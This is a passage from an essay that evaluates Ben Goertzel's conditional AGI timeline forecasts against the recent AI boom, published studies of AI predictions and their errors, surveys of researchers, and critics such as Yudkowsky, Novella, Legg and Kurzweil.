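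Goertzel sees the boom as support for his old argument. He told Shapira that the species "certainly didn't" try in the 2000s but is trying now. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* reports Goertzel's view that AGI could have come by now if society had made the effort. Goertzel contrasted the neglect of AGI with the trillions of dollars the US government found for banks and insurers after the 2008 financial crisis.

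This argument has some merit. The specialists at AGI-09 doubted that more money would help much, and did not expect an even chance of passing the Turing test until 2040. The AGI Society notes that GPT models earlier than Astra had already provided evidence on that test. Machines have learned to converse much sooner than those specialists expected, during a period of enormous investment.

But much of the money came after ChatGPT had succeeded. By Goertzel's account, the people who controlled the resources were unwilling to try hard until ChatGPT startled them in late 2022. ChatGPT was the "AGI Sputnik" he had wished for in 2010, but a rival group built it, using a method he had not favoured.

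Webmind's experience with language suggests that computing power mattered a great deal. Its staff tried to have their program learn language by finding patterns in texts, but dropped this as their main method because it worked badly. Language models later succeeded with a similar idea and vastly more computing power. Goertzel now praises Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which was based on when computers would match the brain's capacity. If Kurzweil's reasoning was sound, 33 people with ordinary equipment could hardly have built AGI by 2016. Goertzel told Shapira that a determined effort in 1995 could also have produced much better chips. That may be true, but it would have cost far more than $5 million a year.

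The boom also counts against Goertzel's choice of method, although the comparison is partly unfair because nobody has spent $100 billion on a design like Hyperon. But neural networks attracted funding through cheap demonstrations. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards to train a network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. OpenCog had more than three programmers in most of its funded years and produced nothing as persuasive. Goertzel's advice to fund many rival teams looks better in hindsight than his confidence in his own design, since one of the rivals made the breakthrough.

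Goertzel told Shapira that language models could be a valuable component of an AGI, as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that the main reasoning system queries. But he thinks they are poor at memory, creativity and checking ideas against reality. He also objects that developers freeze a model's weights after training, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. His team is therefore developing predictive coding, another way to train neural networks, alongside Hyperon's logical reasoning and its programs that evolve by simulated natural selection.

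He can point to signs that the industry is moving toward his approach. Companies now connect language models to memory stores and proof checkers, and he cited 600,000 lines of leaked code from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as evidence of how much conventional software surrounds the model. The Riemann proof is consistent with this trend, since a machine checked it, but it fits less well with his complaint that language models only recombine what people have fed into them. In May he wrote that progress from scaling had flattened, with ten times the training compute giving roughly double the improvement on benchmarks. The results from September to November make it hard to believe that progress from the companies' overall approach is slowing.

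OmegaClaw, an agent Goertzel's team built in 2026, joins a language model to Hyperon's symbolic memory. He told Shapira it was the first time in his AGI career that a practical system had shown far more capability than he thought he was putting in. That is encouraging for his idea of combining methods, but he acknowledged that OmegaClaw was "piggybacking" on language models that other companies had paid to develop.

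If the world began seriously trying to build AGI in late 2022, Goertzel's ten-year forecast runs from then until late 2032. He could object that most of the money is going to a method he considers incomplete, but then his condition, "if we really, really try", would have to mean trying designs like his.

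## What do studies and critics of AI forecasts make of his record?

Researchers who study AI forecasts have mostly treated Goertzel's predictions as entries in a larger dataset. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950 for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used those 95 to test whether experts forecast AI better than other people.

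They reduced each prediction to a single year, then compared 62 they judged to be from experts with 33 from non-experts. Many predictions in both groups gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 from experts and 13 of the 33 from non-experts). The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread. The two researchers concluded that expertise in AI did not improve forecasts of when it would arrive.

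They also tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters pick a date near enough to make their work sound important, but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years gave this weak support.

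Neither explanation fits Goertzel. He was 39 when he gave the ten-year talk, so his deadline fell before he turned 50. He kept choosing dates that would arrive while he was still working. Because his forecasts were conditional on funding, a missed date didn't necessarily prove him wrong, which gave him the kind of protection other forecasters get from distant dates.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" applies better to Goertzel. Grind takes labour and money, while insight takes new ideas. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least on projects they aren't directly involved in. Nobody can schedule insight, and the study's example was the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved. Goertzel budgeted for AGI as though it were mostly grind, and he was estimating his own project. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such an estimate only from someone who had first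 made a good case that no new insight was needed. But Goertzel had admitted in 2010 that several of his remaining problems were each worth a PhD thesis.

### A misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for expertise. It has eight columns for how a person arrived at a prediction, one of which is headed "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, a mark there meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. This mark appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed there had been an error.

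An expert who gave reasons could therefore be classed as a non-expert. Grace lists Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, another AGI researcher, among those who seem to be misclassified. Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about AI, was classed as an expert. Kurzweil and four others were classed as both, because the data included several predictions from each. Grace found only about ten obviously wrong entries, but thought they were enough to make the result a poor guide to what experts know.

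Stuart Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession, and Grace published his figures with the correction. Of the AGI researchers, 54 percent had predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, against 27 percent of other AI researchers. These percentages match seven people out of 13 and six out of 22. If the two groups had the same views, chance would put at least seven of the 13 in that range about one time in nine. The difference may be real, but the evidence for it is weak, and it doesn't show which group is right.

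### What happened to the "if"

Armstrong had to turn very different statements into single years. His rules, listed in *AI timeline prediction data*, were to replace a range with its midpoint, rounded down. If someone predicted an AI above or below human level and gave no other estimate, he used that date unchanged. In an earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he admitted to "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls". He invited readers to make their own estimates, and noted that the data included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

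None of these rules covered a forecast's conditions, so any conditional forecast would be recorded without them. Goertzel's 2008 estimate of 3 to 10 years, given adequate funding, would become 2014. The forecast in his 2006 talk would become 2016, with a Singularity counted as human-level AI and "if we really, really try" left out.

Armstrong and Sotala use the word "plan" for a prediction that someone who carries out a particular scheme will reach a particular goal. Most of what Goertzel said before 2018 is better classed as a plan in this sense, but they left plans for later papers.

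The research group AI Impacts later interpreted the same statements differently in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It looked for the year from which a person thought AI more likely than not to exist. That suits an ordinary forecast but could badly misrepresent Goertzel, because someone who expects AGI within ten years if it is funded, but doubts that the funding will come, may not think AGI likely by that date.

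### AGI researchers as a group

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, and survey results that the original compilers had entered as single predictions. It added a few missing predictions and kept only one per person within any ten-year period, which left 65.

Goertzel made about ten dated statements between 2001 and 2010, several of them repeating an earlier one. The ten-year rule counts them as a single statement. Counted separately, they would be nearly as many as the 13 AGI researchers in AI Impacts' recent data.

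For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among those 13 AGI researchers, 2051 among 16 other AI researchers, 2030 among six futurists, and 2101 among six people from other backgrounds. AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers' earlier dates were partly due to their having made their predictions earlier. With samples this small, including or excluding a few people could move any of these medians by years.

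The people in the data also chose to make their predictions public. AI Impacts expected such volunteers to include more people with exciting things to say or strong agendas, and found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. But AGI researchers seem to be about as optimistic when asked for a date as when they volunteer one. Their median date was 2033 in public statements, 2031 in one set of interviews (some of which were also in the public data), and 2040 in the AGI-09 survey. Their choice of career is a likelier source of bias, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it.

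Goertzel was early even by the standards of this optimistic group. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the median dates at which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI:

| Survey | People | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the impacts of AGI, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Interviews with AI and AGI researchers, 2011–12 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
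| AGI-12 conferences, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |

Goertzel's deadlines of 2016 and 2020 both come before the earliest date in the table. His dates assumed a much greater effort to build AGI, so the comparison isn't exact, but his colleagues at AGI-09 hadn't expected even $100 billion a year to change their dates by much.

Goertzel helped collect further evidence of this himself. According to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed people who had attended the 2011 AGI conference, and 60 of more than 200 replied. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, by whatever definition they liked. So even among people who had attended an AGI conference, a small majority thought it would take longer than 19 years or would never happen.

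### Critics who discuss him by name

Few serious critics have written specifically about Goertzel's forecast dates. A 2026 online list of 34 well-known AI predictions, starting with Herbert Simon's in 1958, includes three by Elon Musk but none by Goertzel. Much of the criticism that names him comes from forum comments, some of which concern his other beliefs.

The most useful exchange is the 2008 discussion in which Goertzel gave his estimate of 3 to 10 years. It followed a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute while Goertzel was its director of research, though the two did not work together on AI. Yudkowsky argued that many AI designs are made up of boxes labelled with mental terms. A reader who sees a box labelled "contemplation" imagines what it would do, but the computer lacks that understanding, so the designer still has to work out what contemplation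 consists of.

In the comments, Yudkowsky, a sharp critic of Goertzel, wrote that Goertzel had thought he could build AGI in a few years and still thought so. Yudkowsky said he had never believed this of his own work. Someone reminded him that in 1996 he had written that a Singularity ought to be possible by 2005, given $100 million a year. That was almost the same forecast as Goertzel's, with a nine-year horizon and a large budget. Yudkowsky admitted making the claim but said he had no memory of it.

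By 2008 Yudkowsky's view had changed. When a reader asked what he would do with a new Manhattan Project, he said it was the last thing anyone needed. He could imagine using at most $10 million a year, and he thought that with luck his researchers would be ready to start coding in a little under a decade. Goertzel named the same yearly sum in the same discussion, but thought ten years of it would be ample to find out whether his design could reach human level. More money could not settle their disagreement, which was about how much science remained to be done.

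Goertzel replied that his estimate might be wrong but was not "a naive or stupid mistake", and that he had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people. This is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but he gave readers no way to check the estimate.

Later that year, Yudkowsky (2008) offered an explanation for such forecasts in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He argued that brilliant people worked on general intelligence in the 1950s because nobody knew how hard it was. Once they found out, the most capable researchers moved to problems they could solve, and AGI attracted people who underestimated the difficulty. He therefore didn't panic when another project promised general intelligence in five years. The essay relies on his impressions of people at conferences, including a creationist, rather than on measurement. Still, his explanation is plausible, and it would account for early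 forecasts even if everyone was sincere.

In 2007 a Futurismic writer suggested in passing that Goertzel had something to sell, but left any debunking to people better qualified. Goertzel's own writing offers some support for this. He gave two of his shortest estimates, 9 to 24 months in 2001 and 12 to 18 months in 2026, while looking for investors. In 2026 he added that it could easily take 36 to 48 months. The need for money may have affected which end of the range he mentioned first.

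Goertzel did, however, tell potential backers that he had no conclusive proof, and he published a survey in which his colleagues doubted the value of more money. A stake in the outcome also doesn't always make a forecast bad. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events, all expected slower progress than occurred. A reader who took a company leader's "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have had a good forecast.

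In March 2024, Steven Novella, a neurologist who describes himself as a non-expert on AI, published the fullest response to a single Goertzel forecast. His article, *Is the AI Singularity Coming?*, examined the case for AGI within three to eight years. He rejected the arguments from recent rapid progress and from Kurzweil's general law of exponential growth. He wrote that some technologies stall, and that airliners, for example, have got no faster in 50 years. He took Goertzel's own system, Hyperon, more seriously because it links many specialised programs, which resembles how he thinks the brain works. But he thought that nobody knew whether general intelligence would emerge from linking them, and that a few years was far too short.

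Novella instead guessed 20 to 30 years, or 2044 to 2054, with less argument than Goertzel had given for his dates. He also treated Goertzel's forecast of three to eight years as being about a Singularity, when it was about human-level AGI. His warning about extrapolation is correct in general, but progress has sped up in the two and a half years since, so the argument he liked least has held up better than he expected.

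### Can such a forecast ever be wrong?

Goertzel regularly defends his projections by saying that they always assumed adequate funding. The obvious objection is that this defence means he can never be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala are more generous to conditional predictions, which they call perfectly valid, since "if A, then B" still rules out A happening without B. They advise readers to extract the parts of a prediction that someone could check.

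Critics can check Goertzel's 2010 plan for an AGI toddler most closely because it specified a team and budget. A lack of funding doesn't excuse any failures in his forecasts since 2018, because he didn't state funding as a condition for them.

### Are AGI researchers always early?

Goertzel's being early doesn't show that AGI researchers always are, partly because a dated forecast of AGI's arrival can fail only by being too early until AGI exists. A forecast of 2016 has already proved wrong, but a forecast of 2080 could be proved wrong in the next few years only if AGI arrived in that time. Any list of failed forecasts compiled before AGI arrives will therefore consist entirely of early ones, whoever made them.

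The dates most AGI researchers forecast have not yet passed. The median in AI Impacts' data is 2033, seven years away. Goertzel's forecast of 2016 was 17 years earlier than the median, so he does not represent the group well.

Older AI forecasts were also better than their reputation suggests. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much of it there was. In a 1972 survey of 67 AI and computer scientists, listed by AI Impacts, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The survey offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, but 2022 was still a much better guess than the famous promises of the period. The original data had counted each survey of this kind as a single prediction, so these 67 scientists together had no more weight than one outspoken scientist.

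Forecasts of achievements smaller than AGI can be too early or too late, and recently AI researchers' forecasts have tended to be too late. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the actual score in September was 94 percent.

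These results show that people who work on AI don't always expect advances sooner than they come, but eighteen months of unusually fast progress can't prove that their AGI forecasts will also be too late. Someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still expect AI to do everything a person can sooner than it will. Yudkowsky's explanation wouldn't imply that forecasts are always too early either. He wrote in 2008 that his low opinion of AGI researchers might not apply after a breakthrough that drew the best minds back to the field, and the successes of neural networks have since had roughly that effect.

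### Legg and Kurzweil

Shane Legg is the best comparison, because he worked for Goertzel at Webmind, saw the same project fail, and went on to co-found DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered about 2025 the most likely year, gave 2028 as the mean of his estimates, and was 90 percent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. The mean can differ from the date with a 50 percent chance, though people often remember his forecast as even odds by 2028.

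The commenter Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when equally capable people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar views. He acknowledged that this was quite likely selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who chose to study those subjects.

Legg's forecast is easier to judge than most of Goertzel's because it has no funding condition and gives a range with a probability. Legg also made interim predictions that readers could check. He expected the fastest supercomputer to perform 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and one did so in 2022. He guessed that within ten years methods such as deep belief networks, a kind of neural network, could do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He was optimistic about the timing but chose the right family of methods.

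Around 2010, a sceptic on a web forum dismissed both Legg and Goertzel, arguing that neither had ideas likely to work. Anyone who rejected Legg's forecast because Goertzel had missed his dates would also have made the mistake of treating the two men alike. Both were optimistic about AGI, but they gave different dates, used different methods and stated their confidence in different ways.

Kurzweil made a narrower prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala treat it as a model of a checkable forecast. It has three years left to come true, or already has if an easy version of the test counts. Kurzweil, Legg and now Goertzel all give dates close to 2029, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Legg and Kurzweil both reasoned from the growth of computing power, and Goertzel has known both men's forecasts for years.

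Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AI critic Gary Marcus disagreed. According to the AGI Society, Marcus pointed to a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed with him that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Legg's post contains no such test, so even a forecast with a date, a range and a probability could leave people arguing over what counts as AGI.
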